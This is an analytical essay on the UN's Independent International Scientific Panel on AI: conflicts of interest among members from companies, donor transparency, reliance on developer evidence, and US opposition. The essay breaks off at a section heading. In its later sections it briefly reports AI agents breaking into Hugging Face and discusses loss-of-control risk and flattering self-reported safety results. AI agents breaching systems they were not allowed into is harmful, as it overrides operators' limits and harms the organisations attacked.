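The Fair Observer article of April 2026 raised the concern that the Panel would become a contest between political blocs. This concern was reasonable because the Panel has members from the United States and China, Israel and Iran, and Russia and several NATO countries.

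The first dispute of this kind came on the day of the appointments. Ukraine abstained, and its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated, according to the UN's account of the meeting. This was Andrei Neznamov, the only Russian on the Panel. The delegate said that, on the available information, the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a managing role at a leading state-owned bank, and that this raised concerns about a conflict of interest. Ukraine did not object to the Panel itself and had joined a statement by the European Union and others welcoming it.

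Ukraine complained about a specific tie, although it was at war with Russia and might have objected to any Russian nominee. The same complaint could be made about experts from any country where the state owns the main employers in AI. The UN answered it only in general terms, with a duty to disclose and a promise to take no instructions.

The preliminary report shows no obvious Russian slant. Its passage on open models names two Russian models, one of them from Sberbank, Russia's largest state-owned bank, but also covers France, the United Arab Emirates, India, Japan and South Korea. Somewhat oddly, the report also lists AI Journey, a conference that Sberbank organises, beside the international AI summits in Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. These mentions are brief, and nothing shows that the Russian member suggested them. Outsiders cannot find out who did, or whether anyone with an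 interest stepped aside.

Ressa told the Assembly that differences between nations had not been the hardest part of the work, and that members had found it "remarkably easy" to agree across them on the overwhelming majority of issues. As a co-chair speaking to governments, she had good reason to say this, but other evidence supports her. Every member approved the report. In the far less diplomatic remarks that Glenn attributes to Bengio, the disagreement was about present and hypothetical harms rather than nationality.

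National background still mattered, since members from developing countries stressed AI's opportunities. But this is a difference of emphasis, and one reason to have members from many places. A consensus can also conceal disagreements if it leaves out the disputed subjects. The Assembly had already excluded military AI, the most likely subject of dispute.

Governments are more inclined than the members to see the Panel in national terms. In June the Polish delegate said his country was happy and proud to have a citizen on it. Brazil's delegate went further, saying that the Brazilian member "embodies the broader approach that Brazil has consistently advocated for". Members serve in a personal capacity, so the Brazilian member is not there to represent that approach, though she may well share it.

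Nearly every delegation praised the Panel's independence that day, and many then asked for a particular emphasis:

- India wanted as much attention to benefits as to risks.
- Russia wanted the work to focus primarily on the interests of the "global majority".
- China hoped for practical and actionable recommendations.
- France urged the members not to be afraid of sounding the alarm.

Bengio turned down the requests for recommendations. The report came out twelve days later, so these speeches are very unlikely to have changed it. The 2027 report will be a better test of the panel's independence, because its authors will have heard from governments before they start writing.

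### The UN as an interested party

The UN has its own interests in what the Panel writes. Several of its agencies work on AI, often with clashing mandates, and they compete for shrinking donations. Oweke writes that they fight over responsibilities, lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at one another's expense, and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Governments therefore wanted the UN to give the Panel only administrative and logistical help. They were also unwilling to hand the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and preferred to draw on the many agencies in the UN's working group on AI.

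The Panel got a compromise that leans towards the Office. The Office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat, which also includes staff from other agencies. The FAQ describes the secretariat's role as logistical and administrative, plus "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", which is broader than governments had wanted. It adds that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve the findings.

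Tucker and colleagues want the secretariat to be clearly separated from the panel's scientific work, because the Office has a policy mandate of its own. The Office was also one of the three bodies that reviewed the applications, so it helped choose the experts it now supports.

The staff list in the preliminary report shows that part of a firewall already exists. It includes nine people from the Office, none of whom helped with drafting. Three people from the United Nations University did help, and they answer to the Panel on all matters of content. The rapporteurs also come from outside the Office, with three from UNESCO and two each from the International Telecommunication Union and the UN human rights office.

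This arrangement has two gaps. The drafting staff must share their work with the rest of the secretariat, but the report does not specify who reads it or whether those readers may comment. The rapporteurs also work for some of the agencies whose rivalry worried governments. Replacing the Office with a committee of agencies, as governments seem to have had in mind, would make the second problem worse.

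A few passages in the report suit the UN's interests. One is the remark about a UN-based platform for dialogue with AI developers, and another is the claim that international bodies such as the UN can play "a critical role" in coordinating global standards for open models. Both views are defensible, and the members may have reached them unaided. But UN staff helped produce the report, so readers will wonder whether the staff influenced passages that recommend, or nearly recommend, more work for the UN. The members could have addressed this doubt by comparing the UN with other possible hosts and setting out the case for each.

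### The rules that Britain asked for

On the day of the appointments, the British delegate urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements. His government raised the matter again in June and also asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting.

The Panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure by July. At the start of that month, the main menu of its website listed the report, members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but no rules. A week later, Tucker and colleagues were still asking the Panel to publish a method for weighing evidence, deciding what counts as consensus and handling minority views.

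The co-chairs described some of the panel's rules to the Assembly. Besides the procedure for approving the report, Ressa mentioned continuing disclosure of interests, confidentiality arrangements, defined roles for support staff, and strict limits on who can attend meetings or see documents. She said that members raise any concern about undue influence openly among themselves. These are sensible precautions, but outsiders can rely only on her account of how they work. The *International AI Safety Report* is more transparent, because the UK government has published the principles and procedures under which national experts advise the report's chair.

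Tucker and colleagues also want the Panel to publish meeting summaries and records of its deliberations. This could make the Panel less independent of governments. Some members live under governments that punish criticism, and others have family or careers in such countries. These members might keep quiet if a record showed who had argued for a passage on surveillance or censorship. The Panel could publish its rules in full without this risk. It could also publish the main disagreements and the reasons on each side, without naming the members who held each view.

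## Independence from AI companies and donors

In the 2025 negotiations, governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the Panel, but according to Oweke they broadly agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. Those companies fund much of the world's AI research, which he thinks tilts that research towards commercial uses and away from AI's effects on society.

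The agreement produced few rules. The UN resolution requires members to disclose conflicts of interest and allows no more than two to share an employer, but it does not limit how many come from industry, so twenty companies could fill all forty seats. Nothing like that happened, but companies could still influence the Panel through the members they employ, the money it receives and the research it reviews.

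### Members who work for companies

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large US technology firms. He does not name them, but the official list from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI points to these four:

- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, from Ethiopia, leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Joëlle Barral, from France, leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
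- Maximilian Nickel, from Germany, is a research director at Meta, where he works on alignment and the democratic governance of frontier AI.
- Silvio Savarese, from Italy, is chief scientist at Salesforce, which sells business software, and a professor at Stanford.

Oweke's count is therefore right if Salesforce qualifies as big tech. None of the four is listed under the United States, whose two members are both university professors, so a reader who looked only at nationalities would miss the American companies.

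His count also leaves out some members with company roles. Román Orús, from Spain, is a co-founder and executive of Multiverse Computing. Tuka Alhanai, from the United Arab Emirates, is a founding partner of an AI services firm, and Awa Bousso Dramé, from Cabo Verde, is chief executive of CoastGIS. Including these three and Andrei Neznamov of Sberbank, eight members, or one in five, have a current company role. Three more have founded or co-founded technology businesses, including Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba Cloud and now directs a research laboratory in China.

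A person's main job is a poor measure of their financial interests, because a founder's shares can be worth far more than a salary. The short biographies on the list do not cover shares, research grants or consulting fees. Leslie Teo, from Singapore, sits on "multiple boards", but his entry does not name them. The entries for Haitao Song, from China, and Carlos Coello Coello, from Mexico, do not give an employer.

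Four of the forty members cannot outvote the rest, and no member has a veto. They could have more influence in a working group. The forty members were divided among seven groups, an average of fewer than six each, so a single company employee could make up about a sixth of a group. The preliminary report's member list does not show who worked on which chapter.

The resistance to hypothetical dangers that Bengio reportedly described does not suggest a split between industry and everyone else, because ordinary academics shared it.

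### Would it be better to exclude them?

Company scientists can know things that outsiders do not. According to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, even government experts mostly see only the test data that developers choose to share. Someone inside Google or Meta may know that a published result is already out of date, or that a promising safeguard failed when engineers tried it on a larger model. Without such people, the Panel would have to guess more often.

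That argument is weaker for these four members than for company scientists in general. They presumably owe their employers confidentiality, so they can steer colleagues away from a mistake more easily than they can explain why it is one. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make two of the strongest public models, have nobody on the Panel. Tadesse's main contribution is probably his experience of using AI in Africa, which is valuable but has little to do with unreleased models.

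The EU set stricter rules for the scientific panel that helps it enforce its AI Act. Its experts may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one, so under that rule all four would have to give up their jobs or their seats. The rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) also require experts to declare any interest that people could reasonably think affects their independence, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and to update the declaration when something changes.

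Banning company employees from the Panel would still leave less visible conflicts of interest. In *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argues that AI providers have spent years setting up think tanks and capturing academia to influence enforcers indirectly. It concludes that the European Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts on its own scientific panel. If that is right, a professor with a large industry grant may be as compromised as a company employee, and the UN Panel would need to know about both kinds of tie.

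The EU has a better reason for a ban than the UN does. Its panel can contribute to decisions against a company, and the company can challenge those decisions in court if the experts were not impartial. The UN Panel only reviews research and cannot penalise anyone, so it seems enough to keep members from working on the passages where their employers have the most at stake.

Meta has released open-weight models, and Google sells access to closed ones. If the 2027 report compares the two kinds, Nickel and Barral could explain to their colleagues how such models work, then leave others to draft and approve the comparison. The Panel would still have the benefit of their knowledge, and readers would have less reason to distrust the result.

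### What personal capacity secures

The members' promise to take no instructions covers employers as well as governments. Tadesse does not speak for his employer, Microsoft, on the Panel. Microsoft has no right to tell him what to write, and he can sign findings it dislikes while still doing what the UN asked of him.

The promise about instructions does not address conflicts of interest. Employees usually know which findings would hurt their company without being told, and they may own its shares or hope for promotion. Oweke adds that some of the four firms have been accused of suppressing their own staff's unfavourable research. The UN does not pay members, so their employers presumably pay for the time they spend on the Panel.

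The European Union's delegate raised these problems at the General Assembly on 19 June, in the session recorded by UN Transcripts. The delegate asked how the Panel kept members' employers out of its internal deliberations and how it avoided bias when it consulted outside experts informally. The delegate also asked how the Panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given how many members had ties to "major tech companies, AI labs, or national research institutes".

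Ressa replied about half an hour later, distinguishing interest from interference. She said governments, companies and civil society all had enormous stakes in the Panel's work and watched it closely, which she called very healthy. She cited the Panel's rules on disclosure, confidentiality and access as safeguards against interference.

Her answer was reasonable on employers' access but poor on managing conflicts, because she did not say who reads the disclosures or what happens when one reveals a problem. Nothing she said would rule out a member declaring a large shareholding in a company and then drafting the chapter on its market. Neither co-chair explained how the Panel guards against bias in informal consultations. These consultations deserve as much attention as membership, since a company scientist on the Panel is at least publicly listed.

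Later in the session, Uganda's delegate said the Panel must remain "unswayed by competing national or commercial monopolies", and Pakistan's delegate asked for safeguards because large technology companies play such a big part in AI research. Ressa then listed four protections: a balanced membership, individual service, collective drafting and continued contact with every region. Collective drafting is the most useful of these against company influence, because any member can challenge a slanted claim or add evidence. But members will look harder at a claim if they know its author has a stake in it, and they are unlikely to correct a bias that most of them share.

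### The donors

The preliminary report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund established with the fortune of eBay's founder. None is an AI company, although the rules would allow OpenAI to donate publicly.

In their article of 8 July 2026, Tucker and colleagues object that the list gives no amounts or conditions and does not separate money from help in kind. They say that this is not evidence of capture.

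Their objection is fair. If one of the four donors had paid 90% of the costs, the Panel would depend on that donor, and readers could not tell from the names alone. The conditions attached to a donation also matter. A government gains little influence by paying for members from poor countries to travel to a meeting, but it could gain a lot by paying for a brief on a subject of its choosing. The resolution calls for publicity "in the interest of full transparency", and a list of names does not provide that.

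Tucker and colleagues also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a body that warns about concentrated power. It is awkward, but hard to avoid, because the Assembly gave the Panel no new budget and the countries that most fear dependence on foreign technology tend to have the least money to contribute.

The Omidyar Network has also given grants to Tech Policy Press, whose editors disclose this under the article. The grants evidently did not stop them from publishing criticism of another body the network supports. That is mildly reassuring about this donor, but the terms of the gift should still be published.

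### Evidence from the companies under review

The Panel's members describe a problem with evidence from AI companies, which is that developers largely design the safety tests their own models must pass. Developers also set their own thresholds for when a model is too dangerous to release, with no common standard or outside check. The members write that assurance of AI safety "largely depends on developer goodwill", whereas drugs and aircraft go through independent testing.

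Tucker and colleagues reply that the members then rely on the same kind of evidence. They say the report's claims about AI's abilities rest heavily on work by developers and people close to them, such as benchmark scores and the estimated doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete. The members do not say how they correct for this.

"Close to developers" covers groups with different ties to the industry. The estimate of task length comes from METR, and many of the benchmark and revenue figures come from Epoch AI, a research group. Both need access to companies' models or data, but neither sells a competing model. Scale AI, which maintains the Humanity's Last Exam leaderboard that the members cite, is closer to the industry because it supplies training data to AI developers.

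The report's dependence on an AI developer is most visible in its box on cybersecurity, which is largely about Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the box, models of this kind found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in code that automated tools had already run five million times. The box also reports a score of 83.1% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, up from 66.6% for the previous generation of models. The members cite Anthropic's announcement of the project but give no separate source for these results.

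Some of these claims are easy to check despite their source. Once programmers have repaired a flaw, others can examine the old code to confirm that it existed. The members also give figures from Mozilla, which used the model on its Firefox browser and went from 20–30 security fixes a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. Mozilla is a more reliable source than the developer because it did not build the model and had to repair the flaws itself. The report lists this as a 1,000% increase, but by its own figures it is at least 1,300%.

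Other claims are nearly impossible to check from outside. Only the companies' records could confirm how much of their new code AI writes. The executive summary states that more than a billion people use conversational AI every week, a figure that depends on companies' own counts of their users. The summary omits the warning, given in a much later footnote, that no provider publishes a comparable total across platforms.

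The members are more careful about other businesses. They warn of "AI washing", false or exaggerated claims about AI, particularly by employers who blame it for layoffs. AI developers have similar reasons to exaggerate their products' abilities, and an additional reason to play down the dangers. The high ability scores and low rates of dangerous behaviour that developers report may therefore both be too flattering. An admission that embarrasses the company deserves more trust, which is one reason OpenAI's disclosures about the Hugging Face breach were good material for the September brief.

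The Panel cannot run its own tests, so if it refused all company evidence, it would have little to say about the newest models. It could instead state beside each important figure who designed the test, who ran it, and whether anyone outside the company has repeated it. That would add a few words per figure and answer most of this objection.

Labels would not make up for research that nobody has done. If companies fund work on new products and neglect the effects on society, as Oweke argues, a review of existing studies will have the same imbalance, however honest the reviewers are. The members can at least point out what is missing, as they did for several subjects, including the effects of AI's global supply chain and the cumulative effects of AI on its users.

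### The five proposals

Tucker and colleagues make five proposals, and think the Panel can carry out the first three itself but needs member states and the UN Secretariat for the last two. The division is somewhat less clear than they suggest, because the resolution left the Panel to write its own rules.

| Proposal | Who should act, according to Tucker and colleagues | What the Panel could do by itself |
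|---|---|---|
| Publish a method for weighing evidence, choosing priorities and settling disagreements | The Panel | All of it |
| Publish meeting summaries, evidence submissions and replies to expert feedback | The Panel | All of it, without naming members who might be at risk |
| Show competing views and say how strong the evidence is for each | The Panel | All of it |
| Publish members' interests and the amounts and conditions of donations; set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on when members must step aside | Member states and the UN Secretariat | Publish members' interests, set up the committee and adopt its rules |
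| Pool donations and separate the scientific work from the secretariat | Member states and the UN Secretariat | Ask for both |

The fourth proposal would do most to limit the influence of companies. It treats disclosure alone as insufficient and calls for the committee to look at the balance of each team of writers as well. Such a check would have been useful for the first report, when members joined working groups largely by preference. No known rule would have prevented several employees of AI companies from joining the group on AI science.

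Pooling contributions would help make the panel independent of donors. Governments would pay into a common fund instead of paying for particular activities, so nobody could match a country's money to a chapter or a brief. Some donors might give less if they could not choose what they paid for, which is a drawback for a panel that is short of money.

The critics disclosed that Dignum had served on the UN advisory body and that their research group, the AI Policy Lab, had received grants from the European Union and the Wallenberg Foundation. The EU funding is relevant because the article defends the EU's AI Act. The critics did not mention that the AI Policy Lab's *Submission to the United Nations* (2025) had advised the UN on the Panel's terms of reference. Knowing about these interests helps readers judge the criticism, though it doesn't make the criticism wrong. Readers have no comparable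 information about most of the Panel's members.

### How other bodies handle declarations

Tucker and colleagues compare how three international bodies handle their experts' interests. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses drugs for the EU, has a searchable database of its experts' individual declarations. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. At the IPCC, experts declare their interests confidentially and a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to follow the medicines agency, because the Panel's own report warns about concentrated power.

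The IPCC's work is much closer to the Panel's than the medicines agency's is. The agency's experts help to decide whether a company may sell a drug, so one biased opinion could earn that company a lot of money. IPCC authors review research, as the Panel's members do, and the IPCC keeps their declarations private. The Panel could therefore defend confidential declarations, but only if it had an independent committee that reviewed them and could require a member to step aside, which matters more than a public database.

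AI is a harder case than climate science because some of the Panel's members work for the companies whose products they assess, and the committee would presumably consist of their colleagues. A sensible compromise would be to publish each member's employers, shareholdings, paid advisory work and research funding, but keep details about relatives confidential. The published list should also include nonprofit posts. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit, and such organisations can gain standing and donations when governments take the dangers of AI seriously.

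The Panel does not appear to have published members' declarations of interests or a conflict-of-interest policy by December 2026, although the most recent evidence is from September. On 21 September, the official list of members still had only short biographies. In its FAQ, the Panel says that members must disclose all financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict, but not who reviews these disclosures or whether the public will see them. Candidates had to declare their interests when they were nominated in 2025, so the UN should already have forty declarations on file. Members could publish their own without waiting for a policy.

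## Whether governments will use what the Panel says

Better disclosure would give governments one less reason to distrust the Panel, but they could still ignore it, since its members cannot make anyone act on a report. The government of the country that leads in AI opposed the Panel before its first meeting.

### The American objection

The General Assembly approved the forty names by 117 votes to 2 on 12 February 2026. It might have done so without a vote if the United States had not asked for one. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China, according to Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The other 72 of the Assembly's 193 members cast no vote. Their absence need not mean disapproval, but the Panel's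 recorded initial support, about 61% of member states, was less overwhelming than the 117 to 2 result suggests.

The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, objected to the Panel "as currently constituted" and called it a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. She said AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate" and that her government would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She also complained about "the non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

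The Panel reviews research and may not prescribe policy, so nobody has to cede authority to it, and no government approves its text. Most of the criticism therefore doesn't apply to it. The complaint about how its members were selected is much stronger, because no independent committee oversaw the selection.

Most of the replies expressed regret, according to the United Nations' account of the meeting. Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, was sorry that anyone had called a vote on such an important matter. Mexico's delegate praised the "reflection and diligence" behind the selection. Spain's delegate, who also spoke for Costa Rica, came closest to a counter-argument, saying that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways that no state can govern by itself. That reasonably answers the claim that AI is none of the UN's business, but it doesn't address the complaint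 about transparency.

Less than six months earlier, the same American government had let Resolution 79/325, which created the Panel, pass without asking for a vote. That same morning, 26 August 2025, the United Nations' record shows that it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. It is unclear why the administration let the AI resolution pass, since its AI Action Plan, published that July, had already opposed giving international bodies a role in AI governance.

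The objections came about four weeks later. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, places them at a Security Council debate the day before the UN launched the Global Dialogue. That week Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, told the UN that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). A US government statement on military AI calls such efforts "counterproductive".

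American doubts about new UN bodies for AI began before Trump's second term. *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations* (Lynch, 2024) reports that a confidential American paper called it "premature" to create such bodies before anyone had established what existing UN agencies could not do. Evidence could have answered that objection, and a later president might take the same position. But the next inauguration is on 20 January 2029, only three weeks before the Panel members' terms end.

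### Whether Washington has moved since

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, delivered in New Delhi later in February 2026, Kratsios (2026) criticised the Global Dialogue by name for maintaining "a general atmosphere of fear". He told other governments that AI governance had to be local. He also offered them American AI systems, several sources of finance to help developing countries buy them, and Peace Corps volunteers to help put them to use. A minister in a poor country who wants computing power this year may find that offer more attractive than the Panel's review of the literature.

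By June the US tone was a little softer. Jacob Helberg, the State Department's senior official for economic affairs, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But he saw potential benefits in coordinating with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure, and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). He added that the administration had not yet decided how to do this.

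The United States took part in July's Global Dialogue, which Kratsios had criticised, but only at working level. An adviser from his office spoke about adoption and economic growth. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports that President Trump, in the September speech in which he rejected a "globalist scheme", also said his government would watch AI closely through the Department of Justice. Yet his government has the narrow agreement with China on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation reported.

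The American position on the UN had not softened by late September, although the government was willing to discuss particular harms with partners it chose. The Panel could still play a small part in such discussions. Two governments that want to tell each other about AI incidents need to agree on what counts as an incident, and they could use a definition from the Panel without endorsing the Panel itself.

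### Influence without power

Commentators disagree about how much a body like the Panel can achieve. The most hopeful, Xiong (2026), argues in *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI* that the UN's strength has depended less on enforcement than on "symbolic authority" and its ability to put widely shared goals into words. His examples are the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which changed what governments could plausibly justify, and the eradication of smallpox, which rival countries worked together to achieve.

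Neither example fits the Panel well. The Declaration states how governments ought to treat people, and the Panel is not allowed to make statements of that kind. Even so, the Assembly did not adopt the binding treaties that followed from the Declaration until 1966. The smallpox campaign had a vaccine that worked, a UN agency to run it and the support of both superpowers. No country stood to lose anything when the disease disappeared, whereas a country that leads in AI may think it has a lot to lose by slowing down.

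Xiong has a better example in his own research. In 2021 he and his colleagues published findings on Bitcoin's energy use, and he recalls an immediate worldwide reaction and a debate that shook the industry. He may be overstating the effect, since researchers tend to remember their own papers as important. Still, the Panel would have to work the same way, by publishing facts that an industry then has to answer for.

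*Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), from the London think tank Chatham House, is less optimistic. It calls the Panel and the Dialogue "mostly powerless" and lists three obstacles: too little money, rivalry between the United States and China, and no means of enforcement. It still expects them to help set the global agenda, and perhaps to produce norms that influence governments without binding them.

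AEI is more pessimistic. Cooperation through the UN is voluntary, and AEI argues that any resolutions will be "effectively impotent" if the United States or China stays out. It also suspects that the UN wants both good safety research and a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, and thinks it naive to expect rules about how companies make AI to spread those benefits more fairly. The Fair Observer article of April 2026 also expected the Panel's reports to be widely cited but to lead to only limited action.

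AEI's argument is stronger on some subjects than on others. The Panel passes no resolutions, and Brazil can use its findings without American consent. A government can protect children from chatbots, or stop its hospitals from buying translation tools that confuse antibiotics with insecticides, whatever the United States does. But AEI's argument is hard to rebut on loss of control, the danger that the Panel's co-chairs have stressed most. The most capable models come from a few companies in two countries, and no law in Brazil would have contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

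Xiong himself raises a related problem, that wealthy private firms drive AI, while national governments are responsible for climate policy and nuclear materials. The contrast is a bit overdrawn, since private companies also drill for oil and build cars. Xiong fears that AI firms could move their headquarters to wherever the rules are loosest. Moving would often not help them, because the EU's AI Act covers companies that sell in the EU, wherever they are based. But they could stop selling there, and Helberg claimed in April that the EU's rules were already pushing American companies away.

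### The climate precedent

Commentators usually cite the IPCC as evidence that a scientific panel can move governments. Oweke thinks climate change and biodiversity show how a body that balances scientific credibility with political legitimacy can spur collective action.

The IPCC's timeline is less encouraging. Envoy Magazine's *Can the U.N. save us from the AI reckoning?* points out that the General Assembly endorsed the IPCC in 1988 and that governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015. The same 27-year gap, counted from the Panel's creation, would end in 2052. A fairer comparison would be the first climate treaty, the framework convention of 1992, which took four years. At that pace, governments would have a general treaty on AI in 2029, when the Panel's first members leave. The AI Futures Project's forecasters would probably consider even 2029 too late.

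The dates also do not prove that the IPCC caused either agreement. Governments had other reasons to sign in Paris, including cheaper renewable energy and an understanding between the United States and China the year before. The IPCC, unlike the Panel, also had governments approve its summaries.

The climate record counts against AEI on one point. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, while nearly every other country has stayed in. An agreement is weaker without the United States, but it can still guide other countries.

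The present American government sees the comparison with climate science as a reason to distrust the Panel. In his September speech, Trump said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all" (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). Kratsios had included climate among what he called "risk-focused obsessions" that serve as excuses for bureaucracy. Supporters who call the Panel an IPCC for AI may reassure Europeans, but they also confirm these officials' suspicions.

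### Geneva and the road to a decision

Just before the Global Dialogue opened on 6 July, Ressa said in an interview that AI needed a multilateral solution and that the UN was the body to provide it. "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" she asked (Kawamori, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*).

Many governments sent delegations to the Dialogue. The summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. On either count, many more countries attended than had voted for the Panel. For some of them,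 it was a rare chance to take part in discussions of AI governance. AEI cites a World Economic Forum finding that 118 countries belonged to no significant international initiative on the subject.

In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) writes that the Panel is meant to build the evidence and the Dialogue to turn it into direction for policymakers. Finlay heads the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, and helped lead the Dialogue's session on safety. She compares current AI policy to regulating road safety without speed limits, crash tests or an agreed definition of a car.

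The Dialogue did not supply much direction. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which its co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build the capacity to use it.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills persist, and closing them takes sustained investment.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
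- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few governments would have disputed any of this before the Panel existed. The preliminary report supports all four points to some extent, but the list omits the Panel's central warning that safeguards are not keeping up with what AI can do. It also omits loss of control and the weakness of safety tests.

The consultations before the meeting help to explain this. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution paper by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), reports that they drew more than 1,500 written submissions and that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups put safety first. Governments took from the evidence what matched the priorities they already had.

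That judgement may be slightly harsh. Brookings held a private discussion of the summer's summits on 23 July, and several participants called Geneva a glass half full. They thought the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that went beyond capacity-building to cover safety and security. If so, the Panel has begun to set an agenda, as Chatham House hoped, although governments have not yet adopted it. Others found the Geneva talks abstract and could not see where they would lead.

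In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke explains that the summaries from Geneva and from the second Dialogue are meant to feed into consultations among governments on common priorities. Those consultations will inform the review of the Global Digital Compact, which he expects between October 2027 and August 2028. At the review, governments could renew the Panel and the Dialogue, let the Dialogue negotiate an outcome, start work on a legal instrument, or shut both down.

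The earliest date for such a decision is therefore fifteen months after the preliminary report, whose figures on AI's abilities will be badly out of date by then. Participants in the Brookings discussion also noted that the Assembly has given the Panel three years but has so far authorised only one more Dialogue. Unless it adds another, the Panel will have no Dialogue at which to present its 2028 report. Guterres, who did much to create the Panel, will not be in office to press the point, because his term ends on 31 December 2026.

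### Requests for recommendations

The largest bloc of the Panel's supporters wants recommendations that the members may not give. At the briefing on 19 June, Uruguay's delegate asked on behalf of the Group of 77 and China whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for developing countries. The bloc wanted to know how to make new kinds of finance work, transfer technology, and overcome barriers in intellectual property and access to data, according to the automatic record at UN Transcripts.

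The co-chairs were right to refuse, given their mandate and how little it would take to confirm American suspicions. But the refusal makes the Panel's findings harder to use for small countries, which, unlike rich ones, may have no officials who can turn a finding about safety tests into a draft regulation. The Panel is supposed to be most useful to these countries.

The EU's delegate asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings clearly pointed to a needed response without overstepping its mandate. The members could answer both the EU and the bloc by setting out options without choosing among them, as they did in their September brief. For example, a review of which financing schemes have brought computing power to poor countries, and at what price, would help a finance minister decide.

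Somebody else then has to make the proposals. The Dialogue does not, because it negotiates nothing and produces a summary by its co-chairs, but regional bodies could. The Caribbean delegations told the June briefing about their own AI task force, which published an interim report with policy recommendations for the region in December 2025. Such a group can apply the Panel's findings to countries that depend on tourism and face hurricanes, and recommend explicitly what governments should do.

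### The high-level week

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had a better audience than in Geneva. It released its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, as world leaders arrived in New York, and Bengio addressed the Security Council two days later. France had organised the session to discuss malicious use of AI and the risk of losing control of advanced models. The breach, which OpenAI had disclosed in July, probably did more than the brief to put those subjects before the Council. Still, ministers who wanted a current assessment from outside the AI companies had the Panel's brief.

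Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them, and international agreements to promote technical solutions that make AI safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for licensing frontier AI.

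Bengio is entitled to make such proposals in a personal capacity, but the news reports identified him as the Panel's co-chair. Few people outside the chamber will distinguish his views from the Panel's, and a government that accuses the UN of trying to regulate AI can now quote the co-chair asking for licences. He would protect the Panel better by making such proposals only when he is clearly speaking for himself.

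*UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that the United States rejected international controls at the meeting, while China called for shared governance. In February the American delegate had urged the UN to concentrate on its core missions, the first of which was international peace and security. The Security Council exists to maintain peace and security, so the American objection evidently goes beyond which part of the UN should deal with AI.

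The heads of two leading American AI companies took a different position from their government. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and for fast and accurate incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that let states assess frontier models. A company risks little by requesting international rules that its own government is sure to refuse. But both men could do part of this without any government, by agreeing with their competitors on a common form for incident reports and publishing the results. If private firms drive AI, as Xiong says, a few chief executives may be a more useful audience for the Panel than many of the delegations in Geneva.

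China's support has limits too. It voted for the Panel in February, but when leaders of more than twenty mostly European countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI before the Assembly met, neither China nor the United States joined them, according to Roytburg. A government can welcome a scientific panel without intending to accept rules based on its findings. China has also proposed a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to host in Shanghai and which twenty-nine countries had signed up to by July.

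### Laws already in force

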